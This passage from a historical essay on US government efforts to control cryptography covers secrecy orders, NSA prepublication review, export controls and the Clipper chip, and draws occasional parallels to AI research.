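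After that letter spread the news, scientists at Bell Labs telephoned people they knew at the NSA, and a *New York Times* reporter prepared a front-page story. Landau reports that the government withdrew the order within two days, although nobody officially told Shamir for another month and a half. The official reason was that the inventors were not US citizens. Defense Department spokesmen said that the Army's reviewers would not have asked for an order if they had known this or known that the work was already public.

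Landau thinks NSA officials probably intervened, and Shamir believed so too. At the New York conference in May, Shamir told roughly three hundred computer scientists that "the NSA guys" had been very helpful behind the scenes. He also thanked the Army's anonymous readers for being so counterproductive.

All three orders gave the inventions publicity that few patent applications get. An order that becomes public also reveals that a defence agency considers the invention worth hiding, which is a kind of existence information, though not a very reliable one. The Army saw the Israeli application because it contained the words "potential military applications", and the law requires such an application to go to every defence agency. A foreign analyst who took the order as proof of a military breakthrough would have been mistaken.

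These cases are a poor guide to how well secrecy orders usually work, because people know of them only through inventors who protested publicly. Most inventors under an order work for the government or its contractors and have no reason to protest. According to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The office imposed 356 new orders that year and lifted 40. The NSA requested two of the new orders, and none applied to an independent private inventor. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a talk by a patent attorney, gives 6,543 orders in force after the 2025 fiscal year, including 18 new ones on private inventors. Outsiders can't tell how many of these inventions have stayed secret.

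### Inman's case for restraint

Inman found the academic interest in cryptography puzzling. As he remembered it, hardly anyone except governments and drug dealers bought encryption in the 1970s. He went to California to ask the researchers why the field interested them, and they told him businesses were connecting their computers and would need protection the government was not going to supply.

An internal NSA panel offered Inman three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for a law, or try to persuade researchers and companies to cooperate. According to an NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, a draft law was "dead on arrival", because both Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls. So Inman turned to persuasion and began to argue his case in public.

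He worried that open research could give foreign governments ciphers that the NSA couldn't break. It could also endanger American codes, which stayed in use for decades. Some equipment in service in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing machines that would still be running in 2030. He also worried that a paper about a new attack could alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own ciphers.

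The last worry is the hardest to answer. A foreign ministry that reads about an attack can test its own cipher and replace it. The NSA then loses a source of intelligence, perhaps for good, and can't describe the loss publicly without revealing whose messages it was reading, while researchers can openly show the benefits of publishing. Academics might also not have known that a result was dangerous, since only the NSA knew which countries used which ciphers. Under those conditions, a request to see papers in advance looks modest, particularly since an author can still publish a paper after a delay but can't withdraw it once it is out.

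Inman had a good example for his argument in differential cryptanalysis, but he couldn't mention it because IBM was still keeping it secret. If a professor had discovered it in 1980 and asked Inman whether to publish, Inman would have had a serious reason to say no.

But researchers had to take such reasons on trust, and Inman gave them grounds for doubt. In a 1979 speech, he said it was "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it. The NSA's own history, declassified decades later, records that the agency tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56.

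Hellman also disputed Inman's view of national security, which focused on messages that the United States wanted to read. In his memo to Stanford's lawyer, Hellman conceded that secret cryptography had helped the Allies win the Second World War, but argued that computers had changed the situation, because a country was now in danger if its banks and businesses had weak encryption. Wallerstein similarly argues that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by altering commercial data, and that too much secrecy about cryptography would make this easier.

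### The dispute over Adleman's grant

The NSA could also try to influence research before it was done. From 1977 the NSF sent the agency cryptography research proposals for comment, but on condition that the NSF would ignore any objection given without reasons. This did not work well as a filter. The NSA had reviewed and approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the NSA's internal history, his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", but Rivest had not yet discovered RSA when he wrote it.

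In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Leonard Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman objected, fearing that the agency would classify whatever it paid for.

The NSF gave him the grant in December 1980 on the condition that he immediately report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. When the NSF proposed the same terms to Rivest, MIT refused. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts, and saw no need for a contractual duty. The NSF and MIT agreed on different wording, and Rivest received his money in September 1981.

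The NSA had failed to take over the funding, but under the condition Adleman was supposed to recognise when he had rediscovered one of the agency's secrets, even though he had no access to them. In April 1982 President Reagan issued an executive order that, as Wallerstein reads it, made researchers on government grants in general responsible for this first judgement.

### Sending papers to the NSA

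Prepublication review means showing a paper to a government agency before publication so that the agency can request changes or ask that the paper not be published. A recent proposal would give the NSA a similar first look at what AI models discover. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding to work out whether academics could accept prepublication review. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

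The group first considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. Its members had not asked for security clearances, so they could not see the NSA's evidence. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any requests for cuts, changes or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even if the committee sided with the NSA, the author could still publish.

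Davida was the only member to vote against the plan. He wrote in a minority report that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that people could use in a real system. He also feared that voluntary review would become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He thought foreign spying on American companies was a greater danger than publication, and he called the agency's efforts "unnecessary, divisive, wasteful".

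There are few records of what happened next. Wallerstein says that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982, while Landau gives 35. Both say it had objected to two. By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500 papers, but the agency had stopped giving exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". In August 1989 a spokeswoman said that it approved about 93 per cent (Markoff, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, 1989). If that rate held for the first 500 papers, the NSA objected to about 35 of them. At least one researcher withheld a piece of work at the agency's request. Nobody counted the papers that authors toned down before submitting or decided not to write.

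Both sides benefited from the arrangement. The NSA saw much of the American research early, which Landau considers a good reason for the agency to stay on friendly terms with researchers. Researchers avoided a law requiring review, and by 1988 Landau saw little of the hostility of ten years earlier. The compulsory review that Davida had predicted had not happened.

The NSA was never fully satisfied with prepublication review. When an author submitted a paper to a journal and to the agency on the same day, referees could read it before the agency had reviewed it, and many authors sent drafts to colleagues even earlier. The agency worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a radical breakthrough, would get out before anyone had noticed it.

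Biham and Shamir published a paper of that kind, on differential cryptanalysis, in 1990, while voluntary review was still running. But they worked in Israel, and Sean Murphy, who had published a similar attack shortly before, worked in Britain. American reviewers could ask foreigners to cooperate but had no leverage over them, and the technique would have become public even if American authors had withheld it.

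### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By 1982 officials were worried about Soviet use of American science in many fields. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to study the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, found that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology but very little of it came from open university research.

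The panel proposed that the government restrict university research only if all four of its conditions were met. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to use. It had to have direct military applications, or be a production technique with both civilian and military uses. It had to offer the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The United States had to be the only source, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that the panel also recommended limits on contract clauses that control scientific information.

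The fourth condition is relevant to independent rediscovery because a government gains little by silencing its own scientists if foreign scientists can publish the same result. Cryptography would often have failed this condition, as Biham and Shamir soon showed.

Wallerstein, whose account is an appendix to the Corson report, doubted that other fields could copy the voluntary review. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than a hundred papers a year. The NSA understood the subject thoroughly and found few papers troubling. AI research today has far more authors, and a reviewing agency would have to find the dangerous papers among a much larger number of harmless ones.

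In September 1985 the Reagan administration settled the general policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and said those results should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded research of this kind, the government should classify it rather than restrict it informally.

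NSDD-189 exempted restrictions in existing statutes, so the Invention Secrecy Act and the arms-export law still applied. It also excluded proprietary research, which companies do for their own use, so a professor with a federal grant could appeal to the directive but a scientist at a private company usually could not.

### Merkle's ciphers

In 1989 Ralph Merkle, by then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote a paper on two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a function called Snefru for detecting changes to a file. DES, which IBM had designed for special chips, ran slowly as software. Merkle estimated that a cipher designed for ordinary computers could be five to ten times as fast and equally secure. Fast software threatened the NSA's interests because it would let people encrypt without buying special equipment.

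Xerox gave copies of the paper to outside reviewers. It also showed the paper to the government because it wanted a licence to export a program. Xerox executives said NSA officials had told them they preferred that the company not publish. The NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper. One of Xerox's vice presidents said holding it back was a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure.

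John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, had a copy of Merkle's paper from one of the reviewers. On June 28 he had passed on rumours about the work to a discussion group on Usenet, a network that carried public messages between computers (Gilmore 1989, *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems*). On July 13, after Merkle phoned to say that Xerox would not let him send the paper to a journal, Gilmore posted the full text, which went to more than 8,000 sites around the world.

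In the accompanying message, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) gave his own version of the dispute. He had heard that a division of Xerox sold a lot of equipment to the NSA, and that the agency had threatened to buy elsewhere. Gilmore sold nothing to the NSA, so it could not put the same pressure on him.

Gilmore had also studied the export rules, which did not require a licence for information that was already published and available to any buyer. He offered printed copies of the paper for ten dollars each, reasoning that once it was on sale, he could legally send it abroad. The government did not prosecute him, and Xerox did not sue. Merkle, who had not asked him to release the paper, wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

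Voluntary review did not protect Merkle. The study group had provided an appeal committee for authors who disagreed with the NSA, but he had no ruling to appeal, because Xerox had made the decision and the agency denied having reviewed the paper. Pressure on an employer can silence an author without leaving a record, and it would not show up in the NSA's approval rate.

The attempt at secrecy also achieved little. It kept the paper out of the journals for a while, but too many people had copies, and the dispute gave one of them a motive to publish. Merkle presented the ciphers in *Fast Software Encryption Functions* (1990) at an academic conference thirteen months after Gilmore's post. Biham and Shamir soon used differential cryptanalysis to break the fastest version of Snefru and a short version of Khafre. Merkle had missed these weaknesses, which people who relied on his designs would have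 wanted to know about.

Inman's review system lasted about a decade. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. He also said that publication had done less harm than he had feared, because hardly anyone outside governments had wanted encryption even when good systems were available. If he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could provide systems to protect private as well as government information. Hellman still believed that he had been right about the need for public cryptography, but he regretted following his ego during the dispute instead of working out what was right.

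Inman's admission deserves some weight because it goes against the position he took at the time. But low demand only partly explains why encryption spread slowly. The government could still stop companies from exporting products that used a cipher, even though it could not stop Americans from publishing one.

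## Export controls on encryption and their long effects, 1991 to 2015

The Arms Export Control Act lets the US president decide which goods count as weapons. In the early 1990s the resulting Munitions List included tanks, body armour, radar and any software that could keep information secret. A company could sell encryption software freely in the United States, but it usually needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The government wanted to keep encryption it couldn't read away from the people it spied on, even though scientists had already published many of the methods.

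The controls dated from the years after the Second World War, when the United States had a little more than half of the world's economy, according to Privacy Ink's *export control*. At that time, foreign buyers had few other suppliers if the Americans turned them down. By the 1990s, they could often buy from a European company or download a free program.

### What a licence required

Each licence covered a particular product, foreign buyer and agreed set of uses. The seller had to write the restrictions into the sales contract and could face prosecution for failing to enforce them. The NSA advised on national security. The State Department could take as long as it liked, refuse on very general grounds and keep its reasons secret, and the seller could not challenge the refusal in court.

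The Commerce Department had a separate list for goods with both civilian and military uses, and its rules were much easier for exporters. Officials had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse and had to consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent. Companies therefore tried to get their products moved to the Commerce list.

In 1996 a National Academies committee heard very different accounts of export licensing from officials and companies. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, most of them within weeks. Companies replied that these figures left out the months of negotiation before an application, and the products they never submitted because officials had informally told them not to bother. Some companies would criticise the system only in confidence, because they feared that speaking openly would hurt their next licence application.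 The NSA's approval rate for academic papers similarly left out papers that were never submitted.

### The 40-bit limit

On July 17, 1992, the Bush administration agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to loosen the rules, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). Mass-market software could now move to the Commerce list if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. To test a product, the State Department sent the company a random key and test data, and checked that the product encrypted the data correctly. The product also had to stop users from altering the encryption. If it used a public-key system to deliver the secret key, that system could use a number of at most 512 bits, a limit that caused trouble again in 2015.

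A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, 65,536 times fewer than a DES key. The National Academies committee could find no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Many people outside the government assumed that the NSA would let a product leave the country only if the agency could easily break it. On that view, every approval accidentally revealed what the NSA could do. The committee pointed out that people who reasoned this way would never trust any key length the agency accepted.

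The export limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where it had no legal force. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape, which made an early web browser, sold North Americans a boxed version with 128-bit encryption, but the version anyone could download had only 40-bit encryption. Most Americans used the downloadable version. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows with 40-bit encryption worldwide, and customers who wanted stronger encryption had to install it themselves.

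### Publishing a method and exporting a tool

The rules treated a cipher differently depending on its form. A description in words or equations was "technical data", which anyone could publish in the United States, while a program that carried out the same steps was a product. The National Academies committee concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but not contain the spread of knowledge. Under a 1980 State Department notice, scientists needed no approval to publish technical data, but did need it to reveal the same kind of data to a foreigner in a talk or an informal discussion. Officials seldom enforced this requirement.

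In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email with public-key cryptography. He told people not to use it outside the United States, but someone else posted it on Usenet and it quickly spread abroad. By 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether posting a program on an American computer counted as exporting it.

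The National Academies committee thought the government's real concern was how many people might use PGP. Two copies abroad were no threat to national security, but 20 million might be. The rules did not mention the number of users, so officials could act only by treating the program itself as a weapon.

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the rules in 1994 with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained source code. The State Department told Karn that he could export the book, but when he asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, it told him that the disk was a munition.

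Karn sued, but Charles Richey, a federal judge in Washington, ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996). He assumed that the constitutional right to free speech covered the code, but held that the government was restricting the disk because it would help foreigners encrypt their messages, not because of the ideas it expressed. Karn argued that the restriction was useless because foreigners could get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to second-guess the president on foreign policy. He also noted Karn's admission that the code took more time and effort to use from the book than from the disk.

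The National Academies committee gave a better argument for treating the disk differently. It explained that no single barrier keeps a technology from an adversary, so a government relies on many small ones. Having to type in a long program is one of them, because the typist may make mistakes. But this barrier has to be overcome only once. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a new version of PGP and corrected the errors. The work took more than 70 people over a thousand hours, and after that anyone could copy the result.

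As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish a cipher he called Snuffle. He had described it in a paper, two short programs and a set of English instructions. The department answered that he needed a licence for all of them. It did not concede that he could publish the paper until 1995, after he had sued.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The majority held that the export rules violated the right to free speech because they required scientists to get permission before publishing, gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline once a case went to the president, and allowed no court review.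 But Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not protect all software, and it left open whether a licensing system with proper safeguards would be lawful.

The third judge, T. G. Nelson, thought the majority had misunderstood what source code is mainly for. In his view, Bernstein might want to discuss his code, but most people who export encryption software want to encrypt messages with it. That is true of most users, but it doesn't help a scientist who can't explain his work properly without the code. The ruling had little time to influence other courts. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew it later that year so that a larger group of judges could hear the case.

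Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law, according to *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001). A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, finding the code mainly functional. An appeals court unanimously reversed that decision in April 2000. American Journalism Review's *First Amendment Watch* reported that the court compared source code to a musical score, which expresses something to musicians though most other people can't read it. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether national security justified the export restrictions.

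By then the government had rewritten the rules. Courts sent all three cases back to trial judges at some point because of such changes, and the Supreme Court never heard any of them. The Junger decision is still precedent that free-speech law protects source code. None of the cases settled whether the government may require a licence to publish working code. Courts would face that question again if Congress tried to license cryptographic research by AI.

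### Finding the keys in public

Anyone could calculate that a 40-bit key was weak. In 1995, people outside government began to prove it by finding keys, and then moved on to DES.

| Date | Target | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40-bit RC4 | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
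| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | About 250 workstations | 3½ hours |
| June 1997 | 56-bit DES | Thousands of volunteers' computers | Less than 5 months |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours |

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to decrypt an order sent to Netscape's online shop. The order had a fictitious name and address, but it used the encryption that Netscape's foreign customers relied on. Doligez used computers at three French institutions and found the key after trying just over half the possible keys. He noted that many people had access to as much computing power. Six months later a student at MIT did the same on a single machine, which tested about 830,000 keys a second.

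These attacks cost little because they used existing computers that were otherwise idle. DES was much harder to break. In June 1997 a group of volunteers found a DES key by dividing the search among thousands of computers over the internet. The volunteers meant to show that DES was weak, but Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, used their result to argue that breaking it was far beyond what the police could manage. He told the Senate in March 1998 that decrypting a single message had taken 14,000 computers four months.

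Four months after Litt's testimony, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, used a custom-built machine to find a DES key in 56 hours. John Gilmore, who had posted Merkle's paper in 1989, led the project, and Paul Kocher designed the machine. It had more than 1,800 custom chips, each with 24 small circuits that tried different keys at the same time. Each circuit decrypted a piece of the message with one key and checked whether the result could be ordinary text. This test eliminated nearly every key, and an ordinary computer examined the rest more closely. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try every DES key in about nine days.

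The EFF built a machine that was about eleven times slower than the one Diffie and Hellman had designed on paper in 1977, but cost an eightieth as much. It published the chip designs and software in a book, *Cracking DES*, partly because Americans could export printed code without a licence.

Working attacks seem to have influenced the government more than estimates did. Michael Wiener published his design for a million-dollar DES machine in August 1993, and at the end of that year the government renewed DES as a standard without lengthening the key. When it renewed DES again in 1999, after the EFF's demonstration, it recommended triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, and allowed ordinary DES only in older systems. But the estimates also had some effect, since the government had started looking for a successor to DES in January 1997, five months before anyone publicly found a DES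 key.

The effect on export policy is harder to judge. In September 1998, two months after the EFF showed that DES was too weak, the Clinton administration let companies export 56-bit products to almost every country after a single technical review, on terms set out in FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. The National Academies committee had already recommended easy export of DES two years earlier, when it thought DES was good enough for most businesses, and companies had pressed for the change throughout.

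Officials and manufacturers had argued since the 1970s that nobody would build a machine to break DES. The EFF refuted that argument by building one, although experts learned almost nothing new from it about whether DES could be broken. When a laboratory announces an attack but withholds it, sceptics can still make a similar argument.

### Foreign competitors

American companies complained that the controls sent business to foreign competitors. In March 1996 Trusted Information Systems, a security company that tracked the market, counted 1,181 encryption products from American and foreign makers. The National Academies committee gave this number less weight than critics of the controls did, because most foreign products did nothing but encrypt, and customers preferred encryption built into the software they already used. A government study had found no general-purpose foreign software with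 encryption built in.

The committee also read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious mistakes. One British program accepted a single-character key. However, the committee had no reason to think American products of the same kind were any better.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 products used strong ciphers with keys longer than DES's. Some foreign companies advertised that American products came with red tape and weak encryption.

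In four years, the German company Brokat went from barely existing to holding half of the European market for internet banking software. It started by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, then expanded into other software for online commerce. Encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the export controls on encryption had also helped it build a much larger business in other software.

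The survey has weaknesses as evidence. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for it. Hoffman and colleagues found most of the new products through web searches, so some of the growth may reflect better searching. Demand for encryption was also rising everywhere as people began to shop and bank online, and the survey did not separate that from the effect of American policy. Still, it shows that by 1999 a foreign buyer who wanted strong encryption had many products to choose from. The Brokat case gives a more specific reason to think the controls had helped create competitors.

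### What the delay was worth

Senior intelligence officials told the National Academies committee that they expected to eventually lose access to many foreign messages. They wanted the controls to postpone that loss. The licensing process also gave the government detailed information about new American products. The same information about foreign products would have been much harder to get.

The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made over half of the world's sales of information technology, and few people would go to the trouble of adding encryption to a product that came without it. A program on the internet that only enthusiasts used was a small problem for the NSA. But the controls could not affect the most powerful foreign governments, which developed their own ciphers. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could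 buy it freely, which suggests that lack of interest also slowed its use abroad.

Nobody outside the government can compare the value of this delay with its cost. The intelligence gains are secret, and the committee's estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to more than 100 times that. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances and decided that the classified details were not essential to the main argument. The whole committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually, partly to "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust.

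The government at first relaxed its export controls on encryption only for companies that agreed to support key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. The government's Clipper chip had the same purpose. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* explains that the new rules let a company export encryption with keys of up to 56 bits if it promised to adopt a key recovery plan within two years. The administration began to drop this condition in 1998.

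In September 1999 the Clinton administration relaxed the controls much further. It announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most buyers after a technical review, except in countries it accused of supporting terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The rules took effect in January 2000. They also let people post publicly available source code online without waiting for permission, as long as they notified the government.

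By then, foreign companies were selling strong encryption, the 40-bit and 56-bit limits had become embarrassing, and the government had lost the first Bernstein appeal in May 1999. None of these pressures alone clearly caused the change. The government kept the technical reviews, through which it still learned what American companies were selling. In 2001 the U.S. Department of Commerce argued that the remaining controls could work because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption and most new producers were in friendly countries. In October 2000, the United States had chosen a cipher by two Belgians to become AES, its replacement for DES.

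### FREAK and Logjam

After January 2000, American companies no longer needed weak encryption for their foreign customers, but many left it in their software. When a browser connects to a secure website, they agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s the choices included "export-grade" methods, so that American servers could communicate with browsers sold abroad. These methods used public-key numbers of at most 512 bits. Researchers factored a number of that size in 1999 with about 300 computers. But the old settings seemed harmless because modern browsers did not request them, and many servers kept them for another 15 years.

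In March 2015 researchers at INRIA and Microsoft announced an attack, called FREAK, that made browsers accept export-grade encryption. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi connection, could change the browser's opening message into a request for an export-grade RSA key, which the server would send. The browser should have rejected the key, but bugs in software from Apple, Google and others made it accept. The attacker could then factor the short key and read or change the traffic between the browser and server. By 2015 factoring a key took about seven hours on rented computers and cost about $100. Many servers used the same short key for long periods, so an attacker could factor it once and use it against many visitors.

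A team at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of the secure sites that browsers trusted would still provide an export-grade RSA key. Among the million most popular domains, the share was 12.2 per cent. The NSA's public website was one of the vulnerable sites.

Two months later David Adrian and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It worked against Diffie and Hellman's key exchange and did not depend on a bug in a particular browser. The server signed the numbers it sent, but the signature did not cover the choice of method, so the browser could not detect that an attacker had switched the connection to the export-grade version. Most of the computation needed to break the exchange depends only on the server's large prime number, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of calculation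 on that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. Logjam affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular domains.

Both groups told browser makers before publishing. The companies fixed their browsers to reject export-grade keys, which American law had not required for 15 years.

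## Secret designs vouched for by others: Clipper, Skipjack and Dual_EC, 1993 to 2014

Export controls left Americans free to use strong encryption at home. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES, and the government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, and AT&T agreed to adopt it after the government promised to buy many of the devices, as Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Matt Blaze was then starting his career at AT&T's Bell Labs.

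The government announced the alternative, the Clipper chip, on April 16, 1993. The chip used Skipjack, a new classified cipher designed by the NSA. Officials said openly that they could decrypt Clipper traffic with legal authority. They asked the public to believe that nobody else could, and they invited outside experts to examine the secret cipher and report back. This is the closest parallel in the history of cryptography to an AI laboratory asking the public to trust a result it won't show.

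### How key escrow worked

Under *key escrow*, a third party keeps a copy of a key in case somebody with authority needs it later. Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of it, so neither could use it alone. The chips on a call also set up a shared temporary key for that conversation.

Before the encrypted conversation began, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the law-enforcement access field. It contained the chip's serial number, a copy of the temporary key encrypted under the permanent key, and a 16-bit *checksum*, a short number that the receiving chip used to detect errors and tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field under a key common to all Clipper chips before sending it.

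Police with a wiretap order would record the call, open the field with the common key and send the serial number to the two agencies. With both halves of the permanent key, the police could recover the temporary key and decrypt the call. To stop people from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a field with a valid checksum.

The government kept Skipjack secret for two reasons. Anyone who knew the cipher could build a compatible device without an access field, and publication would reveal techniques the NSA used to protect classified information. Neither reason implied that Skipjack was weak, but customers had no way to check whether it was.

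### Five weeks with the cipher

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, invited eleven experts to examine Skipjack. They would need security clearances and could publish their findings but not the workings of the cipher. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman, who had defended the secret design of DES for IBM in 1976.

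*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes a review of the Skipjack cipher. The reviewers first met on June 21, 1993, and published their findings on July 28. Skipjack's designer explained every feature over three days, and the head of the NSA team that had tried to break the cipher described those attempts. The reviewers then worked separately for about four weeks. Denning ran statistical tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, some of them suggested by Martin Hellman, and found no pattern linking the encrypted text to the key or the message. She also looked for vulnerabilities to differential cryptanalysis. Kent compared Skipjack with classified ciphers he already knew.

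The panel reached three conclusions. First, if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years for trying every Skipjack key to become as cheap as trying every DES key was in 1993, because Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer. Second, there was no significant risk of a faster attack. Third, the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy, because the reviewers had assumed an attacker who knew the design.

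Anyone could check the first conclusion because the key length was public, but it was too optimistic. It relied on nobody having demonstrated a way to break DES, and a month later Michael Wiener published a design for a million-dollar machine that could do it. By the panel's arithmetic, a machine of similar cost could break Skipjack just as quickly in 2029, but a government that spent a billion dollars could do so about 15 years earlier.

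Outsiders needed the panel only for the second conclusion, which rested heavily on the NSA's own account. The reviewers wrote that a full evaluation would have taken many years of labour, so they "concentrated on reviewing NSA's design and evaluation process". They learned that dozens of people at the agency had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. They left the rest of the system, including the access field and the agencies that would hold the keys, for a later report.

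### Guessing the checksum

Blaze got access almost by accident. When NSA staff visited Bell Labs to explain Clipper, he and his colleague Steve Bellovin asked, half joking, whether they could post a summary on Usenet, and the visitors said yes. The agency later lent him a prototype encryption card with a chip from the same family and agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

He set out to learn how the chips forced people to send a genuine access field. The receiving chip did not know the sender's permanent key, so it could not tell whether the copy of the temporary key was real. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 would pass. A user could have her own card test random strings until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real field. Skipjack would still fully protect her messages, but police who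 opened the field would find gibberish.

In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) measured 38 milliseconds per trial, so the average search would take about 42 minutes. That wait ruled out the trick for telephone calls, though it would hardly matter for email or stored files. Sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds.

Blaze's draft, dated May 20, 1994, reached the front page of the *New York Times*. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued on June 2, did not dispute the finding. It said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the access field, and that a criminal would find it easier to use some other encryption product. The claim about criminals was probably right, but Blaze had undermined one of the two reasons for classifying Skipjack, since people could now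 bypass the access field using official hardware, without knowing the cipher.

The panel's findings on Skipjack could not have revealed this weakness, which was in the access field and would have existed with any cipher in the chip. NSA staff had briefed the reviewers on the field's structure, so the reviewers might have noticed the short checksum, but they had not yet reported on that part of the system. Ken Shirriff had already suggested on Usenet in January 1994 that the checksum might be open to guessing, apparently without any connection to Blaze.

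Clipper failed in the market, and Blaze gives his own paper little of the credit. Customers would have had to buy special chips just as software encryption was becoming almost free, and a central store of everyone's keys would have been an obvious target for thieves.

### Skipjack in public

The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998. The next day, after several hours of work, a group of mostly Israeli cryptographers circulated their first observations. By June 30 Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) had released *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, which analyzed a slightly altered version of the cipher.

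Biham, Biryukov and Shamir got their best result with a new form of differential cryptanalysis, which looks for differences that can never occur instead of likely ones. If decrypting with a trial key produces an impossible difference, the attacker can rule out that key. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005) describes an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds that is about four times faster than trying every key. They could not extend it to the full cipher.

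So the NSA had designed a sound cipher. The panel, which had mostly examined the NSA's work, was right about shortcuts, though by a narrow margin. The same researchers had also found that removing just three of the cipher's 320 simplest operations let a personal computer break what remained in seconds. The NSA's designers may have known exactly how much they could leave out, or they may not have known of the new technique and had a little luck. The reviewers had tested Skipjack against the ordinary differential attack, but their report gives no sign that they considered the new one.

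### What the panel's word was worth in 1993

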